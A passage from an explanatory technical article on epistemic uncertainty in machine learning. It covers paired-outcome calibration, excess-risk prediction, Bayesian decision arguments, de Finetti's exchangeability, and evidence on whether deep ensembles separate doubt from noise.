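The method's guarantee requires calibrated predictions of pairs of outcomes, because a predictor can be calibrated on single outcomes while giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities are very different, like the forecaster who could not see the genetic marker. Johnson and colleagues proved that under this condition, a network's epistemic variance equals the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones, across the cases that it treats alike. For example, if the network gives 50% for a group of coins with an epistemic variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of them have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

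They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The aim was to predict the share of people who would choose each label, so an ambiguous photograph had real noise in its labels. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each photograph. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error.

| Method | Estimated gap | Actual gap | Estimated gap, harder version | Actual gap, harder version |
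|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change when its actual error nearly tripled. A finer measure, which compares estimated and actual gaps within groups of similar cases, gave an error of 0.009 for the network trained on pairs and 0.039 for the ensemble. The same type of network trained without pairs had an error of 0.048, so most of the improvement came from the pairs. All three were 94.9% accurate.

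Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. Asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, it might answer that the digit is six. Seeing that answer first made the model about 3.5 times as likely to give it again, which showed that it was guessing. Filtering answers by this increase left fewer false statements than filtering by their probability. But the model was not perfectly calibrated, and a few malformed answers received confidence scores that were far too high.

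The main drawback is the need for paired data. Two people can label the same photograph, but tomorrow's weather will happen only once, so there is no second outcome to pair with the first. The choice of pairs also determines what counts as epistemic. In the drug example, pairing two responses from the same patient would give an epistemic variance of 0.16, because the patient's unknown genetic marker affects both, while pairing responses from two unrelated patients would give zero.

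### Predicting the error directly

The squared gap in these tests is an example of excess risk, the amount by which a predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor with the same inputs. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposes excess risk as the definition of epistemic uncertainty. With squared error, excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

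This definition counts errors that come from having only bad theories. In the earlier example, a drug works for 90% of patients at a medium dose and 10% at a low or high dose, and a model restricted to straight lines predicts about 37% at every dose.

| Dose | Prediction | True rate | Expected squared error | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
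| Medium | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.374 | 0.090 | 0.284 |

With data from unlimited patients, a Bayesian learner restricted to straight lines would settle on the flat line and have no disagreement left. It would also have no reducible uncertainty under Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition, unless the learning method could switch to curves. Their definition shows whether more data would help a hospital's present method, while excess risk measures how much improvement is possible with any method.

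DEUP (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction) estimates excess risk with a second model. The researcher measures the main predictor's errors on data it has not seen, trains the second model to predict the error for any input, and subtracts an estimate of the noise from that prediction. In the drug example, the second model would predict an error of 0.374 for the medium dose, and subtracting the noise estimate of 0.090 would leave an estimated excess risk of 0.284.

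The noise estimate can come from repeated measurements at the same input, such as several patients on the same dose. If the process is known to have no noise, nothing needs subtracting. If nobody can estimate the noise, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper limit on epistemic uncertainty. That is good enough for ranking inputs when the noise is about the same everywhere, but it would again confuse noise with epistemic uncertainty when the noise varies.

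The second model also has to learn from errors already observed, and a hospital that has tested its predictor only on adults has no record of its errors on children. When a learner is still collecting data, Lahlou and colleagues test the current predictor on each new example before training on it, so they do not need a separate test set. But each round of training changes the errors, and they found that the input alone was not enough to predict them. So they also give the second model information such as how many training examples are near the input and how much the predictions of an ensemble or similar model vary for it.

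## The view that one probability is enough for a decision

Someone who has to act once, using only the evidence they already have, may not need to measure epistemic uncertainty. In Bayesian decision theory, they average the theories' predictions into one probability for each outcome (the posterior predictive distribution) and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. They can do this without knowing how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from doubt about which theory is right.

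### Why the theories drop out

Suppose that the loss L(a, y) depends only on the action a and the outcome y. If theory T is right, the expected loss of an action is the sum of P(y | T) × L(a, y) over all outcomes. Averaging over the theories then gives

Σ_T P(T | D) × Σ_y P(y | T) × L(a, y) = Σ_y P(y | D) × L(a, y)

Both sides add up the same terms in a different order, but theories no longer appear on the right side. Two people with the same posterior predictive and the same losses should therefore act alike, even if only one of them knows the correct theory.

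Suppose a bet pays $3 on heads and costs $2 on tails. With the fair coin, its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = $0.50. With the factory coin, its expected value is $2.50 if the coin is loaded toward heads and −$1.50 if it is loaded toward tails, which also averages $0.50. Anyone who cares only about expected money should take the bet with either coin.

The argument also applies when abstaining carries a fixed penalty. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) shows that the best rule is to answer only if the expected loss under the posterior predictive is no more than that penalty. If a wrong guess about the next toss costs $1 and abstaining costs $0.30, a person should abstain for both coins, because the expected loss from guessing is $0.50 with either one.

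The single probability has to be the mean of the theories' predictions. Howard (1988) made this point in *Uncertainty about Probability* when discussing nuclear power plants, for which some people had suggested using the median. As an invented example, suppose a plant's yearly chance of failure is either 1 in 100,000, with 90% probability, or 1 in 100, with 10% probability. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000, so an owner who used the median would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

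According to Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), Frank Ramsey asked in 1926 how people should make decisions under uncertainty, and deduced from a few reasonable assumptions that their degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. Few people noticed until Leonard Savage reached the same result from related assumptions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One typical assumption is that if A₁ is more likely than B₁, and A₂ more likely than B₂, then "A₁ or A₂" is more likely than "B₁ or B₂", provided that A₁ and A₂ exclude each other, as do B₁ and B₂. People who prefer Ellsberg's urn A whichever colour they bet on break this rule. Lindley thought Walley's upper and lower probabilities an unnecessary complication, and had not yet found a problem that could be solved with them but not with ordinary probability.

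The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the distinction between kinds of uncertainty. In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that it makes no difference whether the uncertainty is about an unforeseeable future, a forgotten past or a calculation that nobody is willing to do. On this view, the fair coin, the factory coin and the distant digit of pi should all get the same probability of 0.5.

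### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti also denied that a coin has an "unknown probability". On his account, doubt about a coin's bias is just a way of writing down judgments about sequences of tosses. The supporting theorem, associated with his *La prévision* (1937), is about exchangeable sequences. A person's judgments are exchangeable if the probability they give to a sequence depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order.

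The predictions for the factory coin have this property. The probability of heads starts at 0.5, moves to 0.82 after a head or 0.18 after a tail, returns to 0.5 after one of each, and reaches 0.89 after two heads. Multiplying along each order gives

heads, heads, tails: 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.11 ≈ 0.045

heads, tails, heads: 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.045

tails, heads, heads: 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.045

None of these lines mentions a loading, but by the theorem, anyone with exchangeable judgments about an endless sequence of tosses must predict exactly as if the coin had a fixed bias and they had a probability distribution over it. Here the distribution puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The "bias" is the share of heads in the long run, so a person can use the formula without believing in a hidden probability. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*,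 therefore used exchangeability alone in place of the usual description of trials as independent with an unknown constant probability.

The sequence has to be endless, or extendable without limit. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag that holds one black and one red. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two blacks are impossible. No distribution over a fixed bias can reproduce this, because any such distribution that gives black a 50% chance on each draw also gives two blacks in a row a chance of at least 25%. A person can also change their mind about exchangeability. In Lindley's example, someone sees a few long runs in a series of 0s and 1s and starts to suspect that each result depends on the one before.

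The theorem doesn't make the two coins equivalent. Judgments about both are exchangeable, but the joint predictions differ, and a Bayesian can describe this difference without calling any of the uncertainty epistemic. A joint prediction of everything a person might observe is enough for any decision whose losses depend only on those observations, but a single probability for the next outcome is enough only if nothing else the person observes will matter.

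### When a test is possible

Now suppose the person can accept or decline a bet that pays $1 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet is worth nothing on average with either coin. But the person may be able to toss the coin before deciding. Lindley describes how to value such an experiment by finding the best action after each possible result, then averaging over the results.

A test toss of the fair coin changes nothing. If the factory coin lands heads in the test, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.82, and the bet is then worth 0.82 − 0.18 = $0.64. If it lands tails, the person declines the bet and gets nothing. Each result has a 50% chance, so the test is worth $0.32.

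| What the person learns before deciding | Value with the fair coin | Value with the factory coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| One test toss | $0 | $0.32 |
| Two test tosses | $0 | $0.32 |
| Three test tosses | $0 | $0.38 |
| The coin's bias | $0 | $0.40 |
| How the toss in the bet will land | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The posterior predictive for the toss in the bet is 0.5 in both columns, so it doesn't show whether a test is worth paying for. Mutual information does better, since it is zero for the fair coin, but it doesn't measure how much a test is worth. After one toss of the factory coin, a second toss still carries 0.211 bits of information about the loading. The second toss is worth nothing, though, because even a result that contradicts the first only brings the probability back to 0.5, where taking the bet and declining it are equally good. The last two rows agree with Howard's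 result that knowing the outcome is always worth at least as much as knowing the right probability for it.

Abstaining can also be a way to get information, if it means passing the question to someone who knows more. Suppose an expert who knows each coin's bias will guess the next toss for a fee of $0.30, and a wrong guess still costs $1. With the fair coin, the expert is wrong half the time, so referring the question costs $0.80 on average, against $0.50 for guessing without the expert. With the factory coin, the expert is wrong only 10% of the time, so referring the question costs $0.40 on average.

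This situation suits Franc and Paplham's own proposal to abstain when the expected regret exceeds the cost. Regret is another name for excess risk, and its expected value is zero for the fair coin and $0.40 for the factory coin. The one-probability argument fails here because the loss from referring a question depends on both which theory is right and how the coin lands.

### When many bets share one coin

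Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.001 with the fair coin and 0.17 with the factory coin, as in the earlier example of ten patients. But repetition alone doesn't make the split matter. Someone who commits to ten of the $1 bets has an expected gain of zero with either coin, because the expected gains of the individual bets add up.

The difference between the two coins starts to matter when one large loss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A person who would be ruined by losing $6 has a 5% chance of ruin over ten bets on the fair coin and a 46% chance on the factory coin. Spreading the money over more bets helps only with the fair coin. Over 1,000 bets, the standard deviation of the average gain per bet is about $0.03 with the fair coin and $0.80 with the factory coin, because bets on the factory coin tend to win or lose together.

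The same doubt helps someone who can quit after seeing the first toss. With the factory coin, the sensible plan is to continue only after a head. The other nine bets are then worth $0.64 each, so the whole plan is worth 0.5 × 9 × 0.64 = $2.88. With the fair coin, no plan for quitting is worth anything.

This kind of calculation needs more than a single figure for doubt. Howard points out that the probability of a given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution over the right probability p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Suppose a coin has a 32% chance of always landing heads, a 32% chance of always landing tails and a 36% chance of being fair. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance due to doubt is 0.16, the same as for the factory coin, but its probability of ten heads is 0.32 instead of 0.17.

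Lindley describes a real case of correlated errors. Physicists estimate the gravitational constant by averaging repeated measurements, and their stated margin of error shrinks as they take more. Yet newer estimates usually fall outside the older margins, because measurements made at one place and time share a bias that repetition doesn't reduce.

### When the weights are in doubt

The averaging argument takes the weights on the theories as given. The earlier bet, which pays $3 on heads and costs $2 on tails, is worth 4w − 1.5 dollars on average, where w is the probability that the factory coin is loaded toward heads. With w at 50%, that is $0.50, but if the factory actually loads 80% of its coins toward tails, the bet loses $0.70 on average. Reporting the separate predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, rather than only their average of 0.5, reveals this risk by showing how far the average could move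 if the weights were wrong.

A Bayesian can reply that someone unsure of the weights should put probabilities on them too, and average again. This is right for one person with an opinion about the factory, but less helpful to a group whose members disagree. In 1951, de Finetti proposed that such a group look for decision rules that every member prefers, each judging by their own prior.

| Member's probability that the coin is loaded toward heads | Bet now | Decline | Toss once, then bet only after a head |
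|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.70 | $0 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0 | $1.05 |
| 80% | $1.70 | $0 | $1.77 |

The members disagree about betting now, but all three prefer to test first. So does anyone whose probability is between about 6% and 84%.

Some people want a guarantee that holds whatever weights the theories are given, such as a limit on harm under every plausible theory, which requires each theory's predictions separately. De Finetti warned that such guarantees can be weaker than they sound. For example, if an inspector accepts every hundredth item from a production line of defective items, only 1% of the inspector's decisions are wrong, but every accepted item is defective.

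Wrong weights can also make a predictor's estimate of its uncertainty misleading. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) split a prediction's expected squared error into three parts: the noise, the variance between theories under the correct weights, and a "deployment gap", which is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct average. For the mostly tails-loaded factory, the correct average is 0.26, so a prediction of 0.5 has a gap of 0.058. They tested 17 methods on partly synthetic data for which they knew the correct posterior, and found that most methods' estimates followed the variance more closely than the full expected error and missed the predictors' bias.

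### Different tasks need different scores

Researchers usually can't observe regret, because most datasets have only one label for each input. So they judge measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they work for other tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing data to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal score for each task and finds that the ideal scores differ.

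The ideal score for deciding when to abstain depends on the aim. If the aim is to make the fewest errors on the questions answered, the system should abstain where its total expected loss is highest, which agrees with the one-probability view. If the aim is to minimize regret, it should abstain where regret is highest. If the system has to limit both errors and regret, the ideal score is a weighted sum of noise and regret, with at least as much weight on regret as on noise.

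Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a different quantity, which is how common an input is among unfamiliar inputs divided by how common it is in the training distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on labels or losses. With enough data, a learner could lose all epistemic uncertainty about the right answer for a rare kind of input, even though that kind of input would be as rare as before.

The ideal score for choosing the next example to label is the expected fall in error across all inputs after retraining. An input with high regret can still be a poor choice if it is so unusual that its label would improve few other predictions. If the aim is to learn about the model's parameters, the ideal score is mutual information. A Bayesian learner's expected regret equals mutual information under log loss and variance under squared loss, but neither equality carries over to other losses.

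Paplhám and colleagues then ranked fourteen methods on each task. They used images that several people had labelled and treated the spread of those people's answers as the true probabilities. The table shows the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Everyday photographs | Five specialist image sets (median) | Ages of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
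| Regret, in two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and total error when abstaining | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and detecting fairly similar unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Regret and choosing data | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

A method that identifies regret well may therefore be bad at choosing data. On the specialist images, even using the true regret to choose which images to label did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. On faces it beat random choice, but ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better. An earlier comparison, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), also found that the best measure depended on the task, with mutual information best for detecting unfamiliar images and a measure based on right-or-wrong answers best for choosing data.

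The second row of the table is good news for the one-probability view. In practice, a method that was good for avoiding errors was usually good for avoiding regret, so separating the two gained little. But this is partly a fact about the datasets, in which the inputs with high total error mostly had high regret as well. The two came apart on one set of tree images when the networks learned from the full spread of human answers, and the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25. Even there, combining a typical method's separate estimates of noise and doubt brought it only 9% closer to the ideal than its better estimate alone. (Regret in these tests includes every kind of error that the network makes, not only errors from too little data.)

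| Decision | Quantity it needs | Is one probability per outcome enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Act once, with fixed losses | Posterior predictive | Yes |
| Answer, or abstain at a fixed cost | Expected loss of the best answer | Yes |
| Answer, or refer to someone who knows the right theory | Expected regret | No |
| Abstain so as to limit both errors and regret | Weighted sum of noise and regret | No |
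| Pay for a test before acting | Expected gain from deciding after the test | No |
| Commit to many bets when a large total loss would be ruinous | Joint prediction of all the outcomes | No |
| Act for people who disagree about the weights | Each theory's prediction and the range of weights | No |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Frequency among unfamiliar inputs divided by frequency in the training distribution | No |
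| Choose a label to improve a predictor | Expected fall in error across all inputs after retraining | No |
| Choose an observation to learn which theory is right | Mutual information | No |

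## Do deep ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty?

Several of the decisions in the last section need a measure of doubt as well as a probability, but nobody can calculate that measure exactly for a large neural network. The most common substitute is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. People treat the networks' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on how the networks are trained, how large they are and how many there are.

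### Training an ensemble and reading it

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set. The members differ only because each has different random initial weights and sees the examples in a different random order. The recommended default is five members.

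Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on a random resample of the data containing about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles perform worse, and they note that deep networks usually do better with more data.

For classification, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities with equal weights. If three of five members give a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and the other two give it 10%, the average is 58%, which has an entropy of 0.981 bits. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so 0.469 bits of the total are noise and the remaining 0.512 bits are doubt. This is the same calculation as for the factory coin, with networks in place of theories and equal weights in place of the posterior.

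For regression, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every input. Training minimizes the average over the examples of

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ² shrinks the second term of the loss but raises the first, and the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar inputs. The network can therefore learn where outcomes are noisy without variance labels. The ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the mean of its members' variances and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of their means. If five networks forecast temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 4 (invented figures), the aleatoric estimate is 4, the epistemic estimate is 2 and the total variance is 6.

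Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's total uncertainty was well calibrated and whether it rose on unfamiliar inputs. Splitting that total into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also requires the ensemble's members to approximate the posterior over theories.

### Why the members are not draws from the posterior

If the members were draws from the posterior, a theory with twice the posterior probability would turn up twice as often. Ordinary training does not aim for this. Each step moves the weights w a little way uphill,

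w ← w + ε × (slope of log P(w | D))

where ε is the step size, until they settle near a peak. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that a method for sampling from the posterior would also add random noise at each step, which keeps the weights moving between regions. A deep ensemble has no such noise, and nothing stops two members from settling on the same solution. Its diversity depends entirely on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of separate peaks. Adding members therefore gives no guarantee of approaching the posterior. Even members with different weights may compute the same function, in which case they add no disagreement.

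D'Angelo and Fortuin propose adding a repulsive term that pushes ensemble members apart during training. They show that, with a suitable choice of this term, the ensemble converges to the posterior as the number of members approaches infinity.

Ordinary ensembles can miss the uncertainty that comes from having little data. Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, and each ensemble member has a single adjustable parameter, the probability of heads. The likelihood has only one peak, at 0.7, so every member converges to that value. Because the members agree, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero after ten tosses, and it would also have been zero after the first.

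Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the disagreement in a real ensemble with a bootstrap, which gives the training examples random weights, retrains the model and repeats. For the ten tosses, their version of the bootstrap gives a variance of 0.019, the same as the martingale posterior gave earlier. For neural networks, they trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted dataset. This let them separate disagreement due to the data from disagreement due to the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

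| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ordinary ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An ordinary ensemble therefore measures roughly the seed part and leaves out the data part, which was between a fifth and a little over half the size of the seed part. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the exact mutual information as data accumulate. They think ensembles work so well because an ensemble captures the larger part of that estimate.

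The proof is weaker support than it looks because it assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the data determine one best setting of the weights. If there is one best setting and training finds it, the seed makes no difference, as with the coin. The proof therefore supports the data part, which the ensemble leaves out. Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that training more members may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. If so, extra computing can average away much of an ensemble's disagreement.

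If five networks fit the same photographs equally well but disagree about a new one, the training photographs alone do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since the networks may agree only because the same training procedure led them to the same solution.

### Do the two estimates move independently?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) was the first benchmark of how well different methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It tested twelve methods, including deep ensembles, whose predictions can be split into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Images with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic estimate too. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

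Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas that split total uncertainty into the two parts. They got a correlation of only 0.15 when they estimated epistemic uncertainty with a detector of unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty with an ordinary network's predictions. The detector had an advantage, since its training included the kind of altered images they tested it on.

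De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that if the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties rise and fall together in a dataset, good estimates of them must do so too. They therefore change one deliberately and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same, a property they call orthogonality. They vary epistemic uncertainty by training on 1% to 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples. In both experiments, they use the loss of accuracy as a proxy for the true uncertainty.

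The February 2026 version of their paper compares networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the loss of accuracy.

| Estimate and experiment | Ideal | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt, with less data | 1 | 0.958 | 0.734 |
| Noise, with less data | 0 | −0.902 | 0.904 |
| Noise, with more label noise | 1 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
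| Doubt, with more label noise | 0 | 0.312 | 0.985 |

The doubt estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the label noise in the pretrained ensemble, compared with 0.312 in the ensemble trained from scratch. This is a problem in practice because people often start from a pretrained network. The noise estimate failed in both ensembles. With less data, it fell in the networks trained from scratch and rose in the pretrained ones. It may have fallen because a network with few examples can memorize them and become overconfident, as the coin ensemble would after a single head.

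The two ensembles differed in more than pretraining. The one trained from scratch had ten small networks, while the pretrained one had three larger networks that all started from the same pretrained weights. Sharing those weights removes much of the randomness an ensemble relies on. Correlation also doesn't reflect the scale of the uncertainty estimates, and the pretrained ensemble's estimates were very small throughout.

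*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) measured the size of the effect in Bayesian neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and label noise. When the whole network was trained, the doubt estimate changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in the noise estimate. When a pretrained network was kept fixed and only a new final part was trained, it changed by 0.7% to 1.8%. The two networks also differed in architecture, but the result makes it less likely that the 0.985 is a quirk of one ensemble.

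De Jong and colleagues also trained three larger networks from scratch on ImageNet. The doubt estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with the label noise, but the noise estimate still had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of shrinking the dataset. To limit computation, they used four levels of noise, four dataset sizes and a single run. With only four points, an estimate that rises and then falls as label noise increases could also have a correlation near zero, so the doubt estimate's low correlation is encouraging but not conclusive.

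Whether doubt should be independent of label noise depends on the measure of doubt. After n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the variance due to doubt is about p(1 − p)/n, which is larger for a noisier coin. For mutual information, Jain and Bates extend a formula of David MacKay's that divides this variance by 2p(1 − p). The result is 1/(2n) nats, however noisy the coin is. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats.) So even a perfect learner would fail the label-noise test if it measured doubt by variance, but would roughly pass with mutual information. Consistent with this, a variance-based estimate of the ImageNet ensemble's doubt had a correlation of 0.635 with the label noise.

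Unfamiliar inputs provide another test, because they should raise epistemic uncertainty more than aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues left one class at a time out of the training data and measured how often a test image from that class received a higher uncertainty estimate than one from a familiar class. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, this happened 70.1% of the time with the epistemic estimate and 68.9% with the aleatoric estimate. On images of clothing, the rates were 78.7% and 78.0%. Separating the two estimates would therefore add very little when using an ensemble to detect new kinds of images.

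### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that ensembles of larger networks often disagree less than ensembles of smaller ones. One would expect them to disagree more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying their width and the number of training examples. On handwritten digits, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as the data increased, as it should, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little data, where they had expected it to peak. The wider networks were generally more accurate, so poor training does not explain the result.

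Fellaji and Pennerath also trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s, a standard type of image network, on different amounts of CIFAR-10. Below about a thousand images, more data increased the estimated epistemic uncertainty. They then used the simple networks' uncertainty estimates to tell photographs like those in the training data from pictures of house numbers. This worked less well than random guessing for wide networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. They could not explain the result for small networks.

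In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) suggests that averaging inside a large network hides the disagreement. To show the effect explicitly, he divided 24 networks into groups, treated each group's average prediction as one member, and measured the disagreement between groups. The disagreement fell as he went from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and images of house numbers became slightly harder to detect.

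Suppose each network independently predicts that the factory coin will land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. The variance between networks is 0.16, and the noise estimate is 0.09. If each ensemble member is instead the average of 16 such networks, the variance between members is 0.16/16 = 0.01. The total is still 0.25, so the noise estimate rises to 0.24. The networks disagree as much as before, but the formula now counts most of that disagreement as noise because it is within members rather than between them.

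Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network behaves like one of these groups, because it averages over many units that would give different predictions on their own. To test this, he searched a single wide network trained on handwritten digits for ten sub-networks that used different parts of it but still classified the training digits well. The sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But the search favoured sub-networks that differed from each other, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The ensemble of sub-networks was also worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images from the entropy of its predictions. Kirsch considers the result consistent with his hypothesis but not proof of it.

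D'Angelo and Fortuin give a different reason. Training gets stuck at a separate solution only if moving away from it in every direction makes the fit worse. This is less likely when there are more directions, so large networks depend less on where they start. Theory also suggests this, because under certain conditions infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their starting weights. The conditions matter because differences between the untrained networks' outputs can survive training where there are no data. Kirsch also mentions this theory but calls its connection to his hypothesis speculative.

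If averaging hides the disagreement, a better method might recover it from a single large network, but if all the networks have learned the same function for the same reasons, there may be little disagreement to recover.

An ensemble is not always less useful when its members disagree less. In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. Disagreement can rank inputs correctly by uncertainty even when its values are too small. The values matter when setting a threshold or comparing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. They were too small in the ensemble that Johnson and colleagues tested, which greatly underestimated its own error.

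### What five members cannot express

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (September 2026) that part of the problem comes from the decomposition formula itself. When an ensemble has a limited number of members, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot occur, whatever the networks have learned.

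Suppose five ensemble members choose between two classes and each is completely certain. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats, for splits of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 respectively. An epistemic estimate of 0.1 nats requires at least one member to be unsure, which raises the aleatoric estimate above zero.

For a given total uncertainty, the noise is lowest when at most one member is unsure and the rest are certain. Christensen and colleagues proved this for two classes. For more classes it is a conjecture that their simulations support. When all the certain members choose the same class and the unsure one gives probability s to the other class,

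noise = H(s)/N

total = H(s/N)

where N is the number of members and H is the entropy in nats. Since H(s) is never more than log(2), the noise on this boundary is at most log(2)/N, or 0.139 nats for five members. When the noise is at or below that level, the two figures cannot vary independently. With four members certain, the fifth member's prediction gives these results:

| Fifth member's probability for the other class | Noise (nats) | Doubt (nats) | Doubt as a share of the total |
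|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 90% | 0.065 | 0.406 | 86% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |

The first row is the kind of result to expect from confident networks. The fifth member might give 1% to the other class because some training labels were wrong, or because the data don't rule out another hypothesis. The formula gives 0.011 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.003 nats of epistemic uncertainty in both cases.

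The average prediction in that row gives the other class 0.2%, and five members with that average can show a share of doubt of at most 22%. But suppose that, over many runs, the training procedure would produce one network in 500 that gave the other class 100%, while the rest gave it 0%. The average would still be 0.2%, and all the uncertainty would be doubt. A sample of five networks would nearly always miss the one that disagreed, and five networks that each give the other class either 0% or 100% cannot average 0.2%.

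This restriction applies to many ordinary predictions. With two classes and five members, the aleatoric estimate must exceed the epistemic estimate whenever the average prediction gives one class a probability above about 93%. With ten members, the threshold is about 98%. The estimates are also restricted at the other extreme. If every member spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, the aleatoric estimate is at its maximum and the epistemic estimate must be zero.

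Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where aleatoric uncertainty has to exceed epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits with four sizes of network, from 4 million to 41 million weights, using both deep ensembles and dropout, which gives several predictions from one network. As the networks grew, both uncertainty estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total shrank to about 20% in the largest ones. Accuracy improved, and so did detection of images from three classes kept out of training. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic estimate at detecting those images.

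The geometry explains why epistemic uncertainty is a small share of the total when the ensemble members are confident, but not why they are confident or why they agree. It therefore cannot fully explain the epistemic uncertainty hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found, and Christensen and colleagues say it is only one cause of the collapse.

Adding members shrinks the range of impossible combinations. It also reduces a bias, because a small ensemble underestimates the disagreement among all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Suppose each member is equally likely to give the factory coin a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of heads. The disagreement among all possible networks is then 0.531 bits. The average measured with two members is only 0.266 bits, because half the time both make the same prediction. With five members, the average is 0.432 bits.

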